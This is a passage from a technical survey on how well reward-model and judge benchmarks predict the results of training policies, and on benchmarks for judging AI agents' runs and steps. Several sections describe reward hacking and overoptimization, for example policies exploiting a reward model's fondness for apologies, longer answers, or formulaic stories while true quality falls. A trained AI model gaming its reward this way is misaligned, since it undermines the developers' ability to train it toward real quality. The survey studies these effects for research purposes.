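Deng and colleagues didn't test the verdict alone, so it's unclear how much the diagnosis adds to a bare rejection. They also didn't match the amount of computing used with and without the judge. ARBITER typically takes more than a dozen rounds of reasoning and tool use to review one program, and a policy without a judge could use that computing to make more attempts.

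## Trials that train a model on the judge's scores

Training on a judge's scores changes the policy, whereas using the judge to pick or criticise answers does not. Every batch of scores makes the policy write more of whatever scored well, including answers that the judge overrates.

Suppose a reward model scores nearly all answers sensibly but gives top marks to one odd kind, which the policy writes once in 10,000 tries. A benchmark with 5,000 answers would probably contain none. A training run that samples 200,000 answers would include about 20 even if the policy never changed, and training on their high scores makes the policy more likely to write others like them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to reward apologies, which a policy can exploit by apologising more often.

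The result is overoptimization, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure levels off and then falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, credits the best-known measurements to Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who used a stronger reward model as the standard of quality. Developers usually limit this by stopping training early or adding a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy drifts from its starting point.

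The direct way to test a reward model for this use is to train a policy with it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists agreement with the results of such training among the criteria for a good benchmark. A fair trial changes only the reward model. Li and colleagues, for example, train each policy for 100 steps with the same prompts, starting policy and settings, then grade it with evaluators not used in training. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that such trials are expensive and noisy, and that the result may depend on the algorithm, the computing budget and other settings. Most studies therefore compare only a few reward models.

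### Similar accuracy, different policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each with a different share of its training labels flipped. They had no way to query real human preferences for every answer, so they let one of the ten stand in for the truth and treated the other nine as imperfect copies. Each reward model took a turn as the truth, which gave 90 combinations. The measure of success was

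$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

where $J$ is the average score under the true reward model, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimized for the copy, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimized for the truth. If the starting policy scores 2, direct training reaches 4 and training on the copy reaches 3, the copy has achieved half of the possible gain.

Reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with success in best-of-N and 0.61 with success in training by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. More accurate reward models tended to do better, but those with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

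The most informative test pairs also differed between the two uses. Accuracy best predicted success in best-of-N when the pairs set a middling answer against a poor one, and in PPO when they set a top answer against a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so most of its answers end up near the top of the range. A benchmark whose losing answers are plainly bad would therefore measure accuracy on comparisons that soon stop coming up in PPO training.

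They also worked out what would happen if a reward model's score were the true quality plus random noise, with both normally distributed. In that case accuracy would tell a developer everything. With pairwise accuracy $a$, each extra point of reward would bring on average

$$\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big)$$

points of true quality, where $\pi$ is now the number and not the policy. That is 0.65 points at 80% accuracy and 0.90 at 90%, and true quality would never fall as the reward rose. Some of the best-of-N results fitted this picture. In others, true quality dropped under nearly every copy as selection became stricter, even though the copies were about as accurate as those that caused no drop. The likely reason is that real errors are often systematic, like the fondness for apologies, and a policy can learn to repeat a systematic error but not a random one.

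### Two judges within a point of each other

Lai and colleagues found a clearer example in RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two judges that were less than a point apart in accuracy on HelpSteer3 but far apart in spurious correctness. The same was true on two other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious share, RRM-32B | Spurious share, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
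| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 pairs | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Each judge then supplied the reward for training a copy of Qwen3-8B with PPO. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with one written in advance by another model. The policy received +1 if the judge preferred its answer and −1 otherwise. It also received −1 if its answer was longer than the prepared one by more than 60% for short answers or 40% for long ones, so it could not win just by writing ever longer answers.

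The reward rose steadily under both judges. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge also kept improving on outside tests of science, mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on those tests.

One such pair is enough to show that judges with equal benchmark accuracy can produce different results in training. It can't show that bad reasons caused the collapse, because the two judges also differ in size and in how their developers trained them. Lai and colleagues report one run for each judge, so chance may have contributed too.

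#### How much depends on one judge

Lai and colleagues also compared the trained policies' average test results with their judges' scores. Accuracy correlated weakly with the policies' results, while the fidelity score, which counts only correct verdicts with sound reasons, correlated very strongly. The published correlations are consistent with a set of seven judges, made up of RRM-32B and six Qwen3 models, four of which Lai and colleagues had trained. The correlations also imply an average of about 54.8 for the policy trained with RRM-32B, slightly above the untrained policy's 53.9. That policy may therefore have lost its earlier gains without falling far below its starting point.

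The last two columns give the correlations for the six Qwen3 judges alone, calculated from the published results.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, seven judges | Fidelity, seven judges | Accuracy, six judges | Fidelity, six judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 pairs | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still predicts better than accuracy on all three benchmarks, but by a much smaller margin. Accuracy predicts poorly mostly because of RRM-32B. A developer choosing among similar judges from one family could have done fairly well using accuracy alone.

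#### Training the judge on its reasons

Lai and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained one version of a judge with a reward for every correct verdict, and another with a reward only when the verdict was correct and the reasons matched the reference.

| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Fidelity on HelpSteer3 | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
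| 8B, verdicts only | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| 8B, verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdicts only | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| 14B, verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 54.0% | **61.7** |

The two trained 8B judges give the cleaner comparison because their accuracies are within 0.6 points of each other on all three benchmarks. The judge trained on reasons produced a policy that scored 2.1 points higher. At 14B the gain was 2.3 points, but that judge was also more accurate, so its reasons may not account for the whole gain.

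Most of the policies' improvement was in general chat. With the best judge, the policy's score on Arena-Hard-v2, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 26.5 to 60.2, while its score on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest barely changed, from 67.6 to 67.2. Training on reasons didn't help on every test. With the 8B judge, the policy's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 32.0 before training to 26.9, compared with 30.3 for the verdict-only judge.

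### Where better scores stopped helping

Malik and colleagues ran a larger set of trials to check RewardBench 2. They trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, by PPO with each of 17 reward models and averaged each trained policy's scores over nine tests. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1.

Nine of the reward models came from the Tulu family and were trained on the same kind of prompts as the policy. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Within that group, the correlation between benchmark score and policy score was slightly negative, at about −0.26. Reward models that scored below the group's range did produce worse policies. One with a benchmark score of 41.4 produced a policy that scored 56.4, and one with a benchmark score of 6.1 produced a policy that scored 38.0.

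The plateau may partly reflect the method. Malik and colleagues used a KL penalty and reported the best checkpoint from several settings, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would still score well. A model trained directly on the same preference data, without a reward model, scored 60.3, which is close to the plateau, so the data or the starting policy may have limited the scores.

#### Reward models from a different base

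The table shows five of the 17 reward models. Different developers made "SFT" and "Instruct" by further training the same original Llama 3.1 8B model.

| Base of reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | **72.6** | **56.4** | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | **60.4** |
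| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at picking answers, but training with it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. The second and last rows isolate the effect of the base model, because those two reward models learned from the same data with the same learning rate and number of passes. The Llama version scored 9.5 points higher on the benchmark, but training with it produced a policy 3.1 points worse. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs that used mismatched reward models, this time with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained.

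The Llama reward models also did well on four other benchmark scores, including those from RM-Bench and the original RewardBench, so the problem isn't specific to RewardBench 2. RewardBench 2 scores did predict best-of-N performance well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to a base model that matches their policy, rather than download the reward model itself.

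They don't establish why the base matters, but their result raises another possible explanation for what happened with RRM-32B. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy it trained, which may have given it an advantage unrelated to its reasons.

### Rewards that are too close together

Part of the gap between accuracy and training results has a mathematical explanation. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the difference. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the variance of the rewards over the answers a policy is likely to write:

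$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two answers that the policy generates independently for prompt $x$. If they usually get almost the same reward, the policy has little to learn from, even when the better answer always scores slightly higher.

Suppose a policy writes a good and a bad answer equally often. One reward model gives them 0.51 and 0.49, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Both have perfect accuracy, but the variances of their scores are 0.0001 and 0.16. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, with other factors held fixed. The first model's variance is 1,600 times smaller, so its minimum time is about 12 times longer.

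The proof starts from the known result that low variance produces a small gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update. Razin and colleagues show that the higher-order derivatives are small too, so the objective is nearly flat around the policy and the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins.

They then prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly, while an almost entirely inaccurate one can train it fast if it scores a single good answer far above everything else. A further theorem shows that which of two reward models trains better can depend on the starting policy. If a reward model scores one answer far above the rest, a policy that sometimes produces that answer will learn quickly from it, but a policy that almost never does will not. These two theorems assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every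 possible answer. All the theorems assume exact gradients, which developers can only estimate from samples.

#### The same effect in trained models

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. They used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the true reward. They trained five others on its labels, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own answers. The last kept ArmoRM's ranking of every answer but moved the scores closer together. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing variances.

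| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Even the true reward did worse than one of its imperfect copies for the first couple of passes through the prompts.

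After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true quality was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation shouldn't be generalized, because there were only six reward models and one was built artificially to have perfect accuracy and low variance.

Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With an imperfect reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own reward. But it was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise to match. Variance therefore affects how fast a policy changes, but whether the change improves true quality also depends on accuracy. For best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward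 model is always the best choice.

A benchmark could report variance as well as accuracy, but only for a particular policy. A single leaderboard can't supply it.

### Six reward models and personal preferences

Benchmarks for personal preferences have the same difficulty. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 pairs of answers. Both answers in each pair are of good general quality, but only one meets the user's stated needs. The researchers used six score-only reward models to train a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, by PPO. A larger language model graded the results from 0 to 1, using a list of what each user wanted. The untrained policy averaged 0.136.

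| Reward model | Average accuracy | Policy after PPO | Rank as trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.333 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.142 | 4 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.165 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.093 | 5 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.077 | 6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.329 | 2 |

The reward model InternLM2-1.8B scored close to chance on the benchmark, but the policy trained on its scores nearly tied for the best result. Two reward models with higher benchmark accuracy left the policy worse than it was before training.

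Ma and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.37 between benchmark accuracy and the results of PPO, and 0.26 for best-of-N. On two older sets of personal preferences, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. Six reward models are too few to support their conclusion that the benchmark is a faithful predictor, because a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The narrow confidence intervals they report are for each reward model's accuracy, and testing on thousands of pairs doesn't make up for having so few models.

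Another of their measures, NDCG, looks much better at 0.93. But it weights the top of the list so heavily that a benchmark gets two-thirds of the maximum just by ranking the best trainer first, as this one did.

The training also seems to have been unstable. The policy trained on Skywork-V2-8B's scores scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but 0.04 on arts and 0.02 on society. Ma and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, so the policy could drift freely towards answers that the reward model overrated. A trial with a penalty might have ranked the six differently.

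### When the more accurate judge trained a worse policy

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The task was creative writing, and all the models were from the Qwen3 family. The standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. The smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict its choices.

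At every size, the reasoning judges predicted the standard judge's choices more accurately. Each judge was then used to train policies with online DPO, in which the policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and an update makes the policy more likely to write stories like the chosen one. The standard judge rated the policies on the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into points.

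Policies trained with verdict-only judges reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The exception was the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters. Across all eight settings, the average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. In five settings, the lead was clearly larger than the uncertainty from the stored comparisons.

One run with a reasoning judge shows overoptimization. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from the judge used to train it rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the standard fell from 803 to 501. The two scales aren't comparable, so only the directions of the changes can be compared.

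Training the judge for longer didn't always help either. A 4B reasoning judge was right on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained on the earlier version's scores was better.

#### Doubts about the standard

Raychev and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this result. The judges differed in how they were trained as well as in whether they reasoned, so the study can't show that reasoning itself caused the harm. The verdict-only judges learned by imitating labelled examples, and the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning. The study also covers only one kind of writing, one model family and one main training method, and its uncertainty estimates don't account for variation between repeated training runs.

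The choice of standard is a bigger worry. The standard was also a verdict-only Qwen3 model, so it and the verdict-only judges may both favor features that have little to do with good writing. No people rated the stories, but Raychev and colleagues had a different Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs from the two kinds of policy. It chose the story from the policy trained with the verdict-only judge 42 times, or 52.5% (95% interval 41.7% to 63.1%), which is compatible with no difference.

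High ratings also coincided with formulaic writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated policy trained with a verdict-only judge began with the same line. The study is good evidence that accuracy on a fixed set can misrank judges by how well they train policies, even when the policies are rated by the same standard used to measure accuracy, but it is weak evidence that verdict-only judges lead to stories people would prefer.

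#### Larger judges

Judge size had a more consistent effect. With a 4B policy, larger verdict-only judges generally produced better-rated policies, and this trend continued for judges larger than the policy. Reasoning judges also improved with size, except that the 8B judge slightly outperformed the 14B one.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar benefit for training a 7B policy on general requests. The largest reward model, at 72B, led to the best ArenaHard results, even after an adjustment for style. With a 7B reward model, the policy tended to earn more reward by writing longer answers, while with the 72B one its answer length stayed much more stable. Higher RewardBench scores didn't always lead to better ArenaHard results, and the paper attributes more of the outcome to how easily a policy could exploit each reward model. Larger reward models don't always produce better policies,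 however, since training with the 20B reward model gave the worst results of the six that Ma and colleagues tested.

### Process and critique scores as predictors

The fidelity score is the only measure in these trials that uses a judge's written reasons. Its success in predicting the outcome is slightly surprising, because the policy never sees those reasons. The score can predict the outcome only if the reasons reveal something about what drives the verdicts, such as a tendency to reward headings.

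None of these trials tested the quality of a critique separately from the verdict, or compared the trained policies with their reward models' scores for finding the first error. They leave open whether a reward model that is better at finding wrong steps also trains a better policy. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B and Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, discussed earlier, would make a good test because they are almost equal at best-of-8, but the first scores twice as high on finding errors. Both could give the same form of reward, one number per solution, if the process model's step scores were multiplied together. A researcher could then check whether the policy trained with the process model got more answers right, and whether it produced fewer right answers with flawed working.

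## Recorded agent runs with labels for steps and results

The tests so far mostly concern written answers. An AI agent instead clicks, types, runs commands or calls other programs, and sees the response to each action. Researchers record agents' runs and have people label them, so that a reward model can be tested on how it judges both the final result and individual actions.

### What changes when the steps are actions

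*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 runs by agents that use tools, with a human label on each of 8,509 steps. One reason the paper gives for judging steps separately is that agents can't undo some actions, such as sending an email, whereas a policy can rewrite a wrong line in a solution. Each step is labelled "correct", "wrong" or "neutral". The neutral label is for reasonable steps that achieve little, such as opening a valid link that returns an error. The two judges whose mistakes the paper examines had the most trouble with neutral steps and often called them correct.

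A solution contains everything a judge needs, but a screenshot shows only part of a computer's state. *CUARewardBench* (2025) describes an agent that successfully compressed an image to under 600 KB, though no screenshot showed the file size. Extra screenshots can also make a judge less accurate. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a judge the one screenshot that showed whether the run had succeeded, then added others from the same run. The judge's F1 fell from 68 to 61, but adding meaningless images of the same size did not lower it.

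Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* that the next screenshot often shows whether a click worked, but whether it was the right thing to click may not be clear until several actions later.

An agent may also undo its mistakes, and benchmarks differ in how they label the steps involved. Fan and colleagues count every step that depends on an error as wrong until the agent corrects the error, and they label about a third of steps wrong. Wan and colleagues count a step as wrong only if it harms the final result or a later step uses its faulty output, so they count a detour as correct if the agent recovers from it. They label about 9% of steps wrong. The gap is partly due to the labelling rules, but the benchmarks also use different tasks and agents.

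### CUARewardBench: run verdicts and key actions

A team at Tencent built CUARewardBench from recorded runs by seven agents in OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP. Annotators labelled 272 runs, 139 of them as successful. They also labelled 346 actions from those runs, 182 as good and 164 as bad. A run fails if the final state doesn't match the request, or if the agent has left unwanted changes that someone would have to fix.

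An action is good if it raises the chance that the run will succeed:

$$p(\text{success}\mid o_{i+1},a_i) > p(\text{success}\mid o_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is the screen before action $a_i$ and $o_{i+1}$ is the screen after it. This defines a good step by its effect on value, not by whether it is correct in itself. The paper doesn't describe calculating these probabilities, so the annotators apparently estimated them by judgement.

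The annotators labelled only key actions. A key good action helps a lot and is not an obvious choice, while a key bad action does a lot of harm but looks reasonable. This makes the test hard and keeps the two classes nearly equal, so accuracy is a fair measure. A judge that approved everything would be right on 51% of runs and 53% of actions. However, the benchmark can't measure how often a judge would object to the routine clicks that make up most of a run.

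The table gives results for seven judges, all using the same prompt for both roles.

| Judge | Accuracy on runs | Accuracy on actions | Failed runs caught | Bad actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V-106B | **80.1%** | **66.9%** | 83.5% | **67.7%** |
| Qwen2.5VL-72B | 76.5% | 60.7% | 78.9% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5VL-32B | 75.4% | 64.0% | 82.0% | 59.8% |
| GUI-OWL-32B | 73.2% | 59.5% | 75.2% | 26.8% |
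| GUI-OWL-7B | 69.9% | 58.1% | 63.2% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 59.6% | 55.8% | 69.2% | 43.3% |
| SE-WSM-7B | 54.8% | 54.9% | **91.0%** | 62.2% |

The ranking by accuracy barely changes between the roles. Only the two larger Qwen models swap places, and they are a point apart when judging runs. The kinds of mistakes do change. GUI-OWL-32B caught three-quarters of the failed runs but only about a quarter of the bad actions, so it could filter recorded runs tolerably well but would be little use for finding where a run went wrong.

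Using one prompt for both roles may have made the rankings more alike. With a separate prompt for each role, GUI-OWL-7B ranked fifth of six on runs and second on actions, though the scores just below it on actions were within the margin of error.

#### How much of the run the judge sees

Shang and colleagues report GPT-5's results with two prompts for judging actions. The prompt used for the table shows the whole run, while the other shows only what happened up to the action in question. With the shorter view, GPT-5 approved 92.3% of the good actions and caught 61.6% of the bad ones. With the whole run, it approved 64.8% of the good actions and caught 86.0% of the bad ones. Its accuracy changed much less, falling from 77.7% to 74.9%. The prompts also differ in wording, so the later screenshots may not explain the whole shift.

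#### Accepting unfinished work

The Tencent team examined 53 wrong run verdicts by GLM-4.5V and attributed 19 to faulty reasoning and 16 to misread screenshots. In one case, an agent had to strike through a line of text but missed the last few characters, and the judge overlooked the mistake and accepted the run. *OSReward* (2026), a larger benchmark of run verdicts, found that accepting an unfinished task accounted for two-thirds of all errors and at least 48% of each judge's errors.

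One remedy is to let a judge abstain. The Tencent team combined Qwen2.5VL-32B with two differently prompted copies of GLM-4.5V and counted a verdict only if all three agreed. The combined judge was right 89.8% of the time when it accepted a run and 93.3% when it rejected one. (The 2026 version of *CUARewardBench* gives slightly different figures.) Going by the published rates, it gave no verdict on about 35% of runs and 55% of actions. The team hasn't tested whether an agent trained on the remaining verdicts does better.

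### CUAStepBench: when almost every step is correct

Wan and colleagues labelled every step in their benchmark, CUAStepBench. It has 278 tasks over 177 applications on Android, Windows, Ubuntu, macOS and the web, with a human verdict on each run and 5,634 step labels. They chose runs whose outcomes were uncertain according to their own judging system. An outside expert who judged the runs blind agreed with 80.9% of the final verdicts, so these cases are difficult even for people.

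About 500 of the steps are errors, so a judge that never reports an error is still right about 91% of the time. Wan and colleagues therefore score step judgements by F1 on the errors alone. Unlike VLRMBench's weighted F1, this gives no credit for marking correct steps as correct.

The next table compares three real judges with two useless ones. CUAJudge and SeekJudge both lead a language model through several stages of judging. The first three columns of numbers are estimates from the published precision and recall, assuming exactly 500 errors.

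| Judge | Errors found | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 91% | 0 |
| Flags every step | 500 | 5,134 | 9% | 16 |
| CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B | 63 | 31 | **92%** | 21.2 |
| SeekJudge with DeepSeek and Gemini | 215 | 226 | 91% | **45.7** |
| Shang and colleagues, with Qwen3.6-27B | 285 | 637 | 85% | 40.1 |

The judge with the highest accuracy misses seven of every eight errors, and the judge that finds the most errors has lower accuracy than one that never flags any. F1 ranks the judges more usefully, but a low F1 can still be worse than no judgement at all, because flagging every step scores 16. OS-Themis, another procedure, scored 15.5 with Qwen3-VL-8B, slightly below that baseline.

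A judge's objections are also less reliable when bad actions are rare. When the judge built by Shang and colleagues called an action bad, it was right 85% of the time on CUARewardBench and 31% of the time on CUAStepBench. Most of that drop follows from the rarity of bad actions. On CUARewardBench, the judge caught 73.2% of bad actions and wrongly flagged 11.5% of good ones. At the same rates, if only 9% of actions were bad, about 38% of its objections would be correct, because it would have many more good actions to flag by mistake. A developer who penalised every step this judge flagged on CUAStepBench would be penalising sound steps more than two-thirds of the time.

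#### Does the ranking change?

Six judges have scores for both roles on CUAStepBench. Wan and colleagues report F1 for runs, with successful runs as the positive class. The human expert's published figures imply that 145 of the 278 runs succeeded, so accuracy can also be estimated.

| Judge | Runs, F1 | Runs, accuracy (estimated) | Steps, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge with DeepSeek and Gemini | **74.9** | 68% | **45.7** |
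| SeekJudge-9B | 74.2 | **71%** | 38.0 |
| SeekJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.3 | 60% | 27.3 |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 68.5 | **71%** | 37.9 |
| CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.7 | 68% | 21.2 |
| OS-Themis with Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.8 | 64% | 15.5 |
| Approves everything | 68.6 | 52% | 0 |

By F1, the rankings for the two roles again differ only in the order of the third and fourth judges. But F1 on runs favours lenient judges so much that approving every run would score higher than three of the six. Accuracy is the better measure for runs because successes and failures are nearly balanced, and by accuracy the rankings agree less. SeekJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B falls from third by F1 to last by accuracy because it accepted about 107 of the 133 failed runs.

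The step scores may favour SeekJudge because the other two procedures don't normally judge steps, and Wan and colleagues gave them SeekJudge's step prompt.

Fan and colleagues also found that the judges they tested tended to be more accurate on results if they were more accurate on steps (correlation 0.81), although some judges with almost the same accuracy on results differed clearly on steps. Using both kinds of judgement also improved selection. On GAIA, a set of research tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode picked a successful run out of eight for 56.6% of tasks when it judged only results, and for 64.2% when it also used its step labels. These percentages would fit a set of 53 tasks, so the gain would be four tasks.

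Step scores may also help in training. Wan and colleagues trained an agent to use presentation software, with SeekJudge's scores as the reward. Adding the average step score to the run score raised success on new tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%. Repeated runs typically varied by about two points, so this one gain is suggestive at best. Giving each step its own reward did not consistently improve on adding the average.

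### What a process score adds to the result and the cost

Some evaluators give a whole run one score for how well the agent worked. *CUAVerifierBench*, introduced in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), has separate human labels for the process and the outcome of each run. A developer usually already knows whether the work passed a visible check and how much it cost, so a process score is worth paying for only if it adds to that information.

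*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what such a score adds on 158 programming tasks from seven Python projects. In each task, the agent receives code with a bug and writes a test that should fail because of that bug. It can run the test on the buggy code but never sees the fix.

The visible result is whether the submitted test runs and fails on the faulty code. Yan and colleagues then check the test against a hidden standard. It must pass after they apply the real fix, pass again when rerun, and still fail after an unrelated change to the code. Of 1,255 runs, 722 produced a test that failed on the faulty code, but only 208 of those tests met the hidden standard. The other 514 failed for some reason other than the fault, so a process score could add a lot of information to the visible result.

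A judge reads each run without seeing the fix or the official result. It rates five aspects of the work from 1 to 5, such as how specific the test is to this bug, and the average is the process score. A statistical model then predicts the hidden result twice, first from the visible result and the cost, then with the process score added. The value of the score is

$$\Delta = \text{AUC}(\text{result, cost, process score}) - \text{AUC}(\text{result, cost})$$

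AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. Yan and colleagues always tested the model on a project it had not been fitted to. The result and the cost alone gave an AUC of 0.826.

| Judge | AUC of the process score alone | Gain over result and cost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.642 | +0.014 | −0.011 to +0.050 |
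| Qwen3-8B | 0.676 | +0.020 | −0.014 to +0.060 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.665 | +0.023 | −0.006 to +0.065 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking | 0.700 | +0.018 | −0.012 to +0.057 |
| Qwen3-32B | **0.728** | **+0.050** | +0.013 to +0.095 |

Every score does better than guessing on its own, but only the 32B judge adds an amount clearly above zero. The smaller judges may still add a little, since their intervals extend well above zero. There is stronger evidence that the 32B judge adds more than the others. On the same runs, it added between 0.027 and 0.036 more than each of them, and the intervals for these differences all exclude zero.

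Simple measures of the agent's behaviour could replace much of the 32B judge's contribution. When Yan and colleagues added eight such measures to the statistical model, including the number of searches and test runs, the gain from the judge fell to 0.020, with an interval that just includes zero.

#### Naming the judge

With the same runs and rubric, the gain was 0.014 or 0.050 depending on the judge, so a process score means little unless its publisher names the judge. Reporting only the judge's parameter count isn't enough. Gemma-3-27B matched the 32B judge with a gain of 0.049, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, added 0.010.

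Yan and colleagues argue that publishers should also report what information the judge was given. Including the visible result in the 32B judge's input raised the AUC of its score from 0.728 to 0.831, largely because the score then repeated information the developer already had. Including the real fix made no clear difference.

The gain also depends on the rubric and the agent. Three published methods of scoring runs gave gains from −0.006 to +0.053 on the same data. With the original rubric, the 32B judge added 0.110 on runs by a 4B agent, but only 0.020 and 0.012 on runs by 8B and 14B agents, neither clearly above zero. The visible result was least informative for the weakest agent's runs, which left more for the judge to add.

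The figures come from a single kind of programming task, and two of the seven projects supplied 91% of the successes. The study also doesn't show where between 14B and 32B the change occurs, or how much a much larger model would add. Each run gets one score, so a judge can be useful here without being good at finding the wrong step. The score helped most in deciding which finished runs to trust, and added almost nothing when choosing among several attempts at the same task.

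### Critiques of agents' steps

At least one agent dataset also includes human grades of the judges' critiques. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort, judge 225 runs of customer-service and data-analysis tasks. For each step, the judge was given the run up to that point, wrote a critique and marked whether there was an error. Three professional data scientists, who could see the whole run, then gave each flagged step one of three labels: the critique was correct, the judge flagged the right place but gave poor reasoning, or the judge should not have flagged the step.

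| Judge | Steps flagged | Real errors among them | Critique also right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 430 | 362 (84%) | 250 (58%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 453 | 266 (59%) | 157 (35%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 216 (87%) | 148 (60%) |

The percentages come from the published counts. The paper's own summary gives slightly higher figures for its strongest judge, about 88% and 65%.

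The judges located a real error 844 times in total, but in 289 of those cases, about a third, the critique explained the error badly. Scoring only the step labels would have counted all 844 as correct. An agent using the critiques to correct itself would have received poor advice in those 289 cases.

Pisupati and colleagues had people check only the steps that a judge flagged, so the dataset can't show how many errors no judge caught. It can still be used to compare judges on the same runs. Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B at high effort look almost equal by percentage, but GPT-OSS found two-thirds more real errors.
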